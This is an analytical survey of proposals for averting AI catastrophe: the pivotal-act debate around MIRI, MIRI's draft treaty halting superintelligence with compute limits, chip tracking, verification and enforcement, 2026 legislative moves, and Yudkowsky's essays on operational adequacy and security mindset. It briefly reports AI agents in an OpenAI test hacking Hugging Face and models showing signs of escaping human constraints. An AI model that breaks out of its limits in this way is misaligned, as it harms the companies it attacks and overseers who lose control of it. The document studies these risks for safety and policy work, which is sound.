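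In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) responds to the related objection that a small group shouldn't control humanity's fate. He agrees that it would be better if a competent worldwide collaboration managed the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the task falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. As in MIRI's 2017 plan, lasting decisions about the future would wait until the acute risk period was over. The group would then hand those decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. Soares thinks it would be as tragic for any present-day group to lock in its morals as it would have been for the ancient Romans to lock in theirs. Bensinger compares the group to a fire department, which puts out a fire before asking everyone what to do with the building.

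Soares trusts that such a group would give up its power, partly because the serious alignment researchers he knows already don't want to shape the future by themselves. He also expects anyone competent and sane enough to align an AGI would tend to see why this matters. Both reasons concern researchers, who may not be the people in charge. Neither would reassure a foreign government, which can't check what a company will do once nobody can resist it. Soares says what a well-meaning group should do with the power, but he doesn't answer Christiano's point that others would try to prevent the group from getting it.

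### What the intention does before anyone acts

Critch raised a similar concern two months before the list appeared. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) writes that dozens of people had told him that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down other projects by force. They argued that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the other projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. He had met at least a dozen people who made this argument seriously.

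He accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world allows" other projects to continue, not "the group allows". The conclusion then no longer follows, because someone other than the first group could stop those projects. A company will probably develop other startling abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

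Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does damage years before anyone could carry it out. Rivals who hear of the plan from departing staff will fear for their property and physical safety, so they will take more risks and race harder to build powerful AI first. Other institutions will be reluctant to cooperate with a company that sees them as future targets. The plan also attracts employees who are willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and as the staff grows, they will start to suspect each other. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

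Critch offers these as predictions and has no cases to support them because, to his relief, the leading companies didn't seem to hold such plans. But the incentives he describes are easy to recognize. Greg Colbourn, another reader of Soares's essay on safety, imagined a team that sees a rival's pivotal act begin and immediately switches on its own AI, which it hasn't finished aligning. Using the first team's AI could then cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, even if that AI were perfectly safe.

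Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down the hardware of an AI that is out of control, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it. In a sequel that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quotes item 7 and agrees with it, but draws a different lesson. If no single actor can safely change the world that much, he argues, many states and companies should bring about the change in pieces. His example is an "AI immune system", with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He thinks this would be safer and more practical than leaving it to one laboratory, but doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

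### The replies from MIRI's side

In the comments on Critch's sequel, Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Other readers wondered how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker. One doubted that anyone could make it secure, since it would have to process data from everywhere and accept constant updates.

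The strongest reply to Critch is that reliably stopping every developer on Earth requires coercing some people who don't want to stop, whether one company does it or a hundred governments do. Dividing the work among many institutions can still change how people respond, because they already accept some coercion from governments that they would fight if it came from a company.

Bensinger argued that a policy can be "safer" in the sense of being less likely to cause a bad outcome, even if a bad outcome is no less likely to follow. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented whatever harm faulty tests might have done, but the lack of tests did far more harm. He thinks a norm against pivotal acts could work the same way, because careful projects will already be slower than careless ones and more hurdles would leave them with less time for alignment.

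Bensinger was happy for people to study gradual and shared solutions as well. He objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because humanity would be unprepared if one became necessary. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary could reasonably agree, since discussing them has little downside. But Critch's argument is mainly about companies that intend to carry out pivotal acts, and Bensinger's point about open discussion doesn't show that such an intention would be harmless.

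A commenter on Critch's first essay identified the main disagreement. People who favor pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried about AGI and most institutions aren't. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that these people have considered the possibility of outside help but don't expect to get it.

### If governments can cooperate

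In 2022, Bensinger listed three ways to keep AGI from spreading: a lasting ban that relies on current technology, early AGI, or another new technology such as brain emulation. He said the ban "seems impossible to me" but found the other two promising. In a discussion of Soares's essay on fingerprints, he explained that most hopes for government action seemed to depend on about fifty years of experience with human-level AI, while he expected one to five. Haydn Belfield, who had written about agreements between rival AI powers, thought fifty years was too pessimistic. The ideas behind nuclear deterrence took about twelve years to lead to an arms control agreement in 1972, and the treaty banning biological weapons took about four years from Britain's proposal to its signing.

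Christiano concedes that keeping people from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. But he thinks it is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. A pessimist who gives a pivotal act a 1% chance of working can't dismiss a ban for having only a 5% chance. Christiano says that preferring the pivotal act would require extreme confidence about the details of government policy, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about them to be that confident.

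MIRI came to prefer the ban in 2023. In April 2026, Yudkowsky went further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that unlawful violence would achieve nothing, because stopping one person or company leaves all the others running. He says only "force that has the shape of law" can solve the problem, meaning force that states back, that applies to everyone, and that people can predict and avoid. This is much closer to Critch's view that it matters who does the stopping. Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, and points out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without one. In 2022, he had asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the immune system.

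He has some evidence for Critch's other claim, that companies will be able to demonstrate startling abilities before they reach AGI. He notes that Claude Mythos found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, a feat people would have dismissed as fantasy in 2024. Governments can now see a danger they previously had to take on trust, though they may still fail to agree on a response.

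If they do agree, the step in item 6 fails, because stopping other developers no longer requires an AI that does it. No one then has to run a lethal AI to prevent someone else from running one, and item 9 doesn't matter as long as the agreement holds. The earlier steps still hold. One project can't protect the world by being careful, and a weak AI doesn't stop a rival who wants a strong one.

The time limit in item 4 also still applies, and it affects how severe the ban has to be. Yudkowsky says that a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data center would add very little to what nearly everyone is already forbidden to do. That is true while a superintelligence costs billions. If Bensinger is right that ordinary computers will eventually be enough, governments that let chips and algorithms keep improving would have to watch smaller and smaller groups,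 and finally individuals.

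## An international halt to the development of superintelligence

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft of a worldwide ban that would restrict chips and algorithms as well as companies. The demand behind it goes back to March 2023, when an open letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023) explained in his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the shutdown of the GPU clusters that perform them. Governments would enforce this everywhere, by military means if necessary. He wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

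His reasons for stopping every developer were the same as in his 2022 list, but he now wanted governments to do it, using laws and weapons they already had.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the demand in their book. A month later, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement that called for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The supporters included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am, according to a news report cited in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. People who agree on little else could sign because the statement left open how to enforce the ban.

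In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all on MIRI's technical governance team, try to fill that gap with a full treaty of 15 articles and a commentary on each. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for a halt, so readers don't have to accept MIRI's estimate of more than 90%. They compare this with the nuclear industry, which already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who sides with Christiano on most of the technical disputes could therefore still support a halt. At 10%, though, the drawbacks of a halt matter more than they do at 90%, and a way of reducing the risk with fewer drawbacks would be more attractive.

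### What a halt requires

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't make others do so, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too high, because by Raschka's count the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Building a superintelligence would also take longer than catching up with today's models, though nobody knows how much longer.

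A halt therefore has its own demanding requirements. Leaders in Washington and Beijing have to want it, and every other country that could build a superintelligence has to join or be prevented from going ahead. Inspectors have to find the world's AI chips and check what they are being used for. They also need a way to detect forbidden research, which can be done on a few computers. All of this has to last until alignment is solved, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They wrote the draft so that governments would have something ready if that changed.

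In the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can later admit other powers. A technical body carries out the inspections and can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the council must approve any change that lasts more than thirty days. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join because members may own AI chips and non-members may not buy them, and they propose sanctions against countries that don't join. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments don't recognize it as a state. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

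### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would limit the amount of computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They would prefer to limit what the AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

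DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is four times the limit, so nobody could legally train it again. The draft measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. The training run would take about 11 hours on 100,000 of these chips and about eight years on 16, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

The agreement couldn't take back the original R1, because DeepSeek has published its weights. People could go on using it, but they could train it, or any other existing model, for no more than 10²³ further operations, which is one-fortieth of the number DeepSeek used to train R1. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the main limit, and many of them were freely available. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms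 will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

### Finding the chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. Owners could keep their property. Large data centers would stay where they are and admit inspectors, while smaller groups of chips would move to a monitored building, and their owners would use them remotely. The draft's appendix estimates how long it would take to register groups of different sizes. The training times assume the chips run at half their top speed.

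| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Inspectors would reach all but the very largest groups of chips before the owner could finish a forbidden run, or at about the same time. The largest groups are also the hardest to hide, because a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. Finding 100 chips would require sales records, interviews, informers and sting operations. The treaty text is stricter than the appendix and requires each country to find and move every group of more than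 16 chips within 120 days. Countries would miss that deadline if the appendix's estimate is right.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and a government could use those to start a secret data center.

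Inspectors who have found the chips still have to determine whether their owners are running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, liked the idea of limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In one version, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not enough data for the group to join others efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could set this up without reading anyone's code.

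Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They also found that most of the methods needed years of development, and that until then inspectors would have to make up for the missing technology by entering the buildings. A company or an army with secrets on its computers will resist this. The 2025 draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, but if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

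All of these methods work better the earlier a halt begins. Scher and colleagues judged that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that once AIs can do much of AI research, inspectors will also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which is more invasive and might be impossible. AI seems to be getting closer to that point but not to have fully reached it. METR found in 2026 that AI had probably sped up work at Anthropic, but models did badly at inventing a training method in an Epoch AI experiment.

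### Stopping research

Limits on chips would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept improving algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train after about 15 months. After about five and a half years it would take fewer than 10²², and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without permission. The same arithmetic would apply to any later model that, unlike R1, was dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

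The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Each country would have to punish violations, and the technical body would decide exactly which research is restricted. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. As a precedent they cite American law on nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never fully tested that rule, and it covers a narrower subject than machine learning, which people use for tasks as varied as translation and drug discovery.

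*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance. Some are meant to find secret projects: governments could pay informers and offer their families asylum, interview researchers, search buildings under international warrants, or pose as buyers and recruiters. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

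Other methods apply to companies that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Inspectors could work inside the company full time, as they do at American nuclear plants. An AI could read all of the company's code and alert people only when it finds something suspicious, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown the AI everything, and that the AI was competent and couldn't be tricked. Scher particularly likes checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar techniques. A secret team might discover a technique on a few hidden computers, but this check would expose the team if it tried to use the technique in a large data center.

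The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands, and the 2025 draft mentions a common belief that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The equipment is harder to monitor. About half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number the agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could find every such group of chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at larger scale.

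Scher informally guesses that if the research became a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the five and a half years in the R1 example would become at least 55. Progress would probably slow by less, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work and the few who carried on might be unusually able. The guess also depends on people doing the research, and AIs may soon do most of it. A hidden project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential informers. Partly for this reason, Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem. Overall, he remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions.

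### Enforcement, and how long it has to last

The draft lets any member respond if a country in the agreement, or someone outside it, is about to break its rules. Except in an emergency, the responding member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center. It has to announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article made the same threat without these rules, and Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think an explicit threat deters better.

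Proponents of a halt cite as precedents the sanctions and air strikes against Iraq's weapons programs and Iran's nuclear program, though neither country had nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. The precedents therefore apply best to small states and least to China and the United States, the two countries most likely to be able to cheat.

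The draft's voting rules have a similar weakness. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, and the council starts with only two members, China and the United States, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty that bans chemical weapons gives the accused country no right to refuse, although Scher notes that no member has yet used this kind of inspection. The other side could still learn something from a refusal. Both powers would also keep their own spies and satellites, and either could act on what it found without the council's approval. But the agreement would then depend much more on the fear of war that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other than on its own procedures.

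The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving problems and broadly agreed on what works, and once a single, internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Yudkowsky hopes people would use some of the time to make humans more intelligent. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still be attacked if it tried to build a superintelligence.

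If the agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. At 5% a year, the chance would be 21%. Even if it collapsed after 20 years, researchers would have had that time to work on alignment. But the race that followed might be shorter than today's, because chips and stolen ideas could have accumulated in the meantime. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to choose between the risk that a secret project will succeed and the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

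The 2025 draft rejects a harsher version that would destroy existing chips and the factories that make them, because people would lose the AI they already use. Under that version, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to stop it. The draft is milder on this point than the 2023 article, which called for shutting down the large clusters.

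### Objections to a halt

Opponents have called a ban unenforceable as well as harmful. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports that a coalition of technology leaders and scholars described one as a "historic mistake" that would drive research underground or to less trustworthy governments. If only one country banned superintelligence, research would move to such governments, and MIRI's six-month estimate supports this. Under an enforced worldwide ban, some research would still go underground, but it would have to do without large data centers, open hiring, ordinary investors or published results. How much this would slow the research depends mainly on how far better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed. If ten more years of secret work would be enough to build a superintelligence on a few hundred chips, the ban would only postpone the disaster.

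Governments might also abuse a system that tracks computers and interrogates researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence first might gain unrivaled power, and between one and ten people could control it. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, public reporting and oversight by several countries.

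That reply is aimed at readers who think alignment might succeed. MIRI itself thinks the winner of the race would almost certainly lose control of the AI, leaving nobody to become a dictator. Someone who does expect alignment to succeed would be comparing a power grab that might happen with surveillance that a halt would definitely bring. The comparison would favor the halt if surveillance stayed limited to large groups of chips and a few thousand specialists, but much less so if algorithms improved until inspectors had to check home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible.

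A halt would also directly deprive people of whatever better AI would have done for medicine, science and prosperity. Scher and colleagues concede this, along with losses for investors and the end of America's technological lead. They reply that people could keep today's models and go on developing AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery. How much this helps depends on how many of the benefits need general intelligence. Patients whom a more capable general model would have saved would still die, and over a halt of several decades there would be many of them. If the alternative were a 10% chance that everyone dies, most people would probably accept a delay of a few years, but it is less obvious that they would accept thirty years.

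Governments could try a shorter pause and then decide whether to extend it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer an agreement that leaders can end early to one they would have to renew. They also reject waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because once an AI can cause a catastrophe, every copy of it has to be controlled. This argument has become stronger as the best models have improved. Some other pessimist roadmaps, such as *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, also favor stopping early.

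The draft's appendix sets out stages to make a start possible. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods, and only then agree on binding limits. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also developed in steps, but it took decades, and the pessimists think there may be only a few years.

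### Governments in 2026

By September 2026, proposals that had looked extreme in 2023 had reached legislators. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, says the ban would cover any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition in MIRI's draft. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

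The sponsors know that a national ban isn't enough. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require the new department to seek international agreements. Sanders also urged President Donald Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Another representative, Ro Khanna, asked for a more modest agreement with China, covering basic inspections and safety standards.

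The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both houses in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026, judged that strong legislation on AI had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Any such law might also be much weaker than a ban. Common Dreams reported that when Sanders and Casar first announced their plan, two other representatives introduced a bill that asks only for voluntary guidelines on AI agents. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind, which lack the government's support, very rarely become law.

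Other governments have mostly called for control without agreeing to stop anything. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, describes a week in September when the subject dominated the UN General Assembly. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre welcomed all this but wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself.

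In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to maintain, as many opponents of a halt do, that Beijing would never take the danger seriously.

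The most visible obstacle is President Trump's stance on AI. He told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Roll Call quotes him saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The first remark might leave room for a direct deal with Xi, which is how MIRI's stages begin. The second leaves less room, because a president who sees superintelligence as a prize has no reason to give up a lead in the race for it. MIRI believes that whoever gets there first loses along with everyone else, and Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to change their minds once they understand this. That may happen, but leaders could also hear the same warnings and conclude only that the technology is very powerful.

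MIRI is also trying to change public opinion. In November it started an advertising campaign, "Do Not Accept", which it plans to run in cinemas and on outdoor posters in New York. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that the public "never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. In a LessWrong comment, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. Viewers may also confuse superintelligence with AI in general, because Trump has begun to call all AI "superintelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake.

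## Institutions good enough to carry out the work

A halt wouldn't remove the need for a careful AI project, because MIRI expects the halt in its draft treaty to end with one. The people running that project will have to properly apply whatever alignment researchers have learned, and the pessimists doubt that any existing organization could do this.

A method that reliably aligns an AI makes the world no safer if whoever has the AI doesn't carry it out. Suppose the method takes a year and rules out the fastest ways of training. A company whose rival is three months behind might skip the method or do only three months of the work. It might give the job to a team with no authority to delay a launch. Or it might follow the method correctly until someone steals the unfinished system and doesn't complete the remaining steps.

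### Six dimensions of operational adequacy

MIRI's 2017 plan gave the work to an "operationally adequate" project. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) explains what that would take. He wrote it in November 2017, but MIRI's staff never produced a revision they were happy with, and they published the original a few days before his list of lethalities. For each dimension, he describes several levels, starting with a token effort.

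| Dimension | A token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge don't oppose the very idea of aligning AGI | People who can be trusted with a running AGI have both legal and practical control of it |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery unpublished, at some cost to their standing | The project keeps dangerous ideas from outsiders, and from its own staff who don't need them |
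| Strong operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Even a major government couldn't quietly steal the system without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders are committed to a future that humanity would want, and put avoiding harm ahead of their own bright ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Leaders know that an AI won't automatically obey them, and have hired some people to work on it | A technical lead who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited authority, and the project writes down and monitors its safety assumptions |
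| Requisite resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project is about two years ahead of everyone else |

A project needs all six because each one guards against a different failure. For example, excellent alignment researchers can't help if the system is stolen before they finish, and perfect secrecy doesn't stop an owner who wants to use the system to rule the world.

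The dimensions also conflict with each other. If a project publishes nothing and admits nobody, outsiders can't judge whether its leaders deserve trust. Christiano warned that states would see a company with overwhelming power as a threat. His warning applies to an adequate project as much as to a reckless one, since the two would look alike from outside. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem, as he doubted that a project could get military-grade protection without giving up control to whoever provided it.

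He also set a standard that MIRI could not meet in its own, much safer work. In a comment on the essay, Bensinger said that one of the two things MIRI most lacked was competent executives who understood its aims and could run a large alignment project mostly on their own.

### Security mindset

The alignment mindset in the table draws on what the computer security expert Bruce Schneier calls the "security mindset", the habit of noticing how things can be made to fail. Yudkowsky divides this habit into an easier half and a harder one in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional.

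Coral first explains that an attacker is worse than an ordinary bug because an attacker searches for inputs that make a program misbehave. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and searches for a bad input may find one quickly. According to Coral, the searcher doesn't have to be hostile, so the lesson can also apply to an AI, which searches for ways to reach its goal and may find one its makers never considered.

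Amber and Coral then discuss how a computer should protect its users' passwords. Amber would encrypt the password file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral calls this ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The defense fails if someone gets both the file and the key. Coral would have the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can check a password against but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file still can't log in, so it matters much less whether anyone reads the disk.

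Adding more defenses like Amber's helps less than it appears to. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each of seven hidden keys, the chance of finding them all would be one in ten million. But an attacker who can read the disk directly gets all seven at once, so the real chance may still be close to 10%. The code that hides the keys may also contain a bug that lets the attacker in.

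Coral thinks the deeper skill is looking for assumptions that a system could do without. Companies used to send email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received bounced messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. It would have been better to send the email in a way that didn't rely on the assumption than to estimate how likely it was to fail.

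Yudkowsky takes the same approach to AGI. When someone told him that an AI left running overnight was unlikely to improve itself very fast, he replied that nobody should have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. It should also use only the abilities its operators have approved, so that their safety doesn't depend on how quickly they can say no. Both measures work only if the AI stops and waits, so corrigibility has to work first.

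Coral suggests writing down the reasons for believing a system is safe, then restating them as plain facts that someone can check. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes a claim that every password is at least as hard to guess as one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely strings, and that no attacker will make more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses holds if the system rejects guesses less than a second apart on the same connection, the attack lasts under a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These conditions allow about 800 billion guesses, which gives the attacker less than one chance in a thousand of finding a given password. Yudkowsky wanted to replace "my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with facts of this kind about what gradient descent can produce. He sketched an example but admitted that it still relied on too many words like "safe" and "enough".

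In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. Coral concludes that he is picturing how the drones will work rather than how they could fail, and that no adviser can save the project.

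An adviser would have to win an argument every time she wanted something changed, and would soon use up her influence. For a new and complicated system, Coral wants three security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Security also limits how much a company can build. OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be secure, does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't check more code carefully enough.

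Mr. Topaz also can't just hire a better replacement. Coral cites what the investor Paul Graham calls the design paradox: people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most chief executives don't have it, so Samsung couldn't have hired another Steve Jobs even if one had applied. An executive without security mindset would also struggle to tell a real expert from someone who talks well about risk. If Yudkowsky is right, investors or regulators who force a reckless AI company to appoint a head of safety will probably get the wrong person.

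The dialogues' claims about passwords are more convincing than their claims about people. Yudkowsky invented Mr. Topaz and gives no test for Coral's rare talent. Coral can't say how to teach it and admits that the line between its two halves is fuzzy. Real companies have also done better than the fictional one. PayPal succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, which its founders hadn't expected to face. But PayPal could afford to lose money to criminals while it learned, and a company running an AI able to overpower humanity couldn't safely learn from its failures in the same way. Coral also concedes that an ordinary careful programmer can often manage a simple system by following standard practice, so the talent matters most where no standard practice exists, as with superintelligence.

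### A field without veterans or a plan

Yudkowsky judges AI safety research by the same standard in items 37 to 43 of his list. Item 37 says that people facing a very hard problem usually start out full of hope, ignore the tired veterans who warn them, fail repeatedly, and become tired veterans themselves. The scientists who planned the 1956 summer project on AI at Dartmouth College thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance that summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Their optimism did no lasting harm. With AGI, he argues, the first big failure would kill the people who should have learned from it, so he tells researchers to adopt the veterans' pessimism immediately.

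This is good advice about untested schemes, but it doesn't show how hard alignment is. Someone who expects to become more pessimistic later should already be more pessimistic now, and the dispute is about whether researchers should expect that.

He doesn't think money would fix the field. According to item 38, a billion dollars would mostly produce noise, because the field can't recognize real progress. In item 40 he rejects paying famous scientists $5 million each to switch to alignment, because they made their names in fields where it was quickly obvious which results were good, and this is rarely so in alignment research. He would have more hope in promising large rewards for good work after it is done.

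He wants people who notice lethal problems without being told, an ability he connects with security mindset in item 39. In item 41 he says that agreeing with his list doesn't show this ability, but writing it unprompted would have. Items 42 and 43 contrast humanity with a "surviving world", which would have had a written, public plan decades ago. The people in charge there would look for flaws in their own proposals, and half of the young physicists who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. He adds that many of those worlds would die anyway.

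Bensinger was somewhat more hopeful about having more people work on the problem. In the discussion of the adequacy essay, he said the most useful thing the world could do was to have hundreds of people try hundreds of approaches and see which worked. But he agreed that nearly everyone working on the problem full time made assumptions so optimistic that their results wouldn't matter, such as the assumption that alignment will generalize as well as capabilities do.

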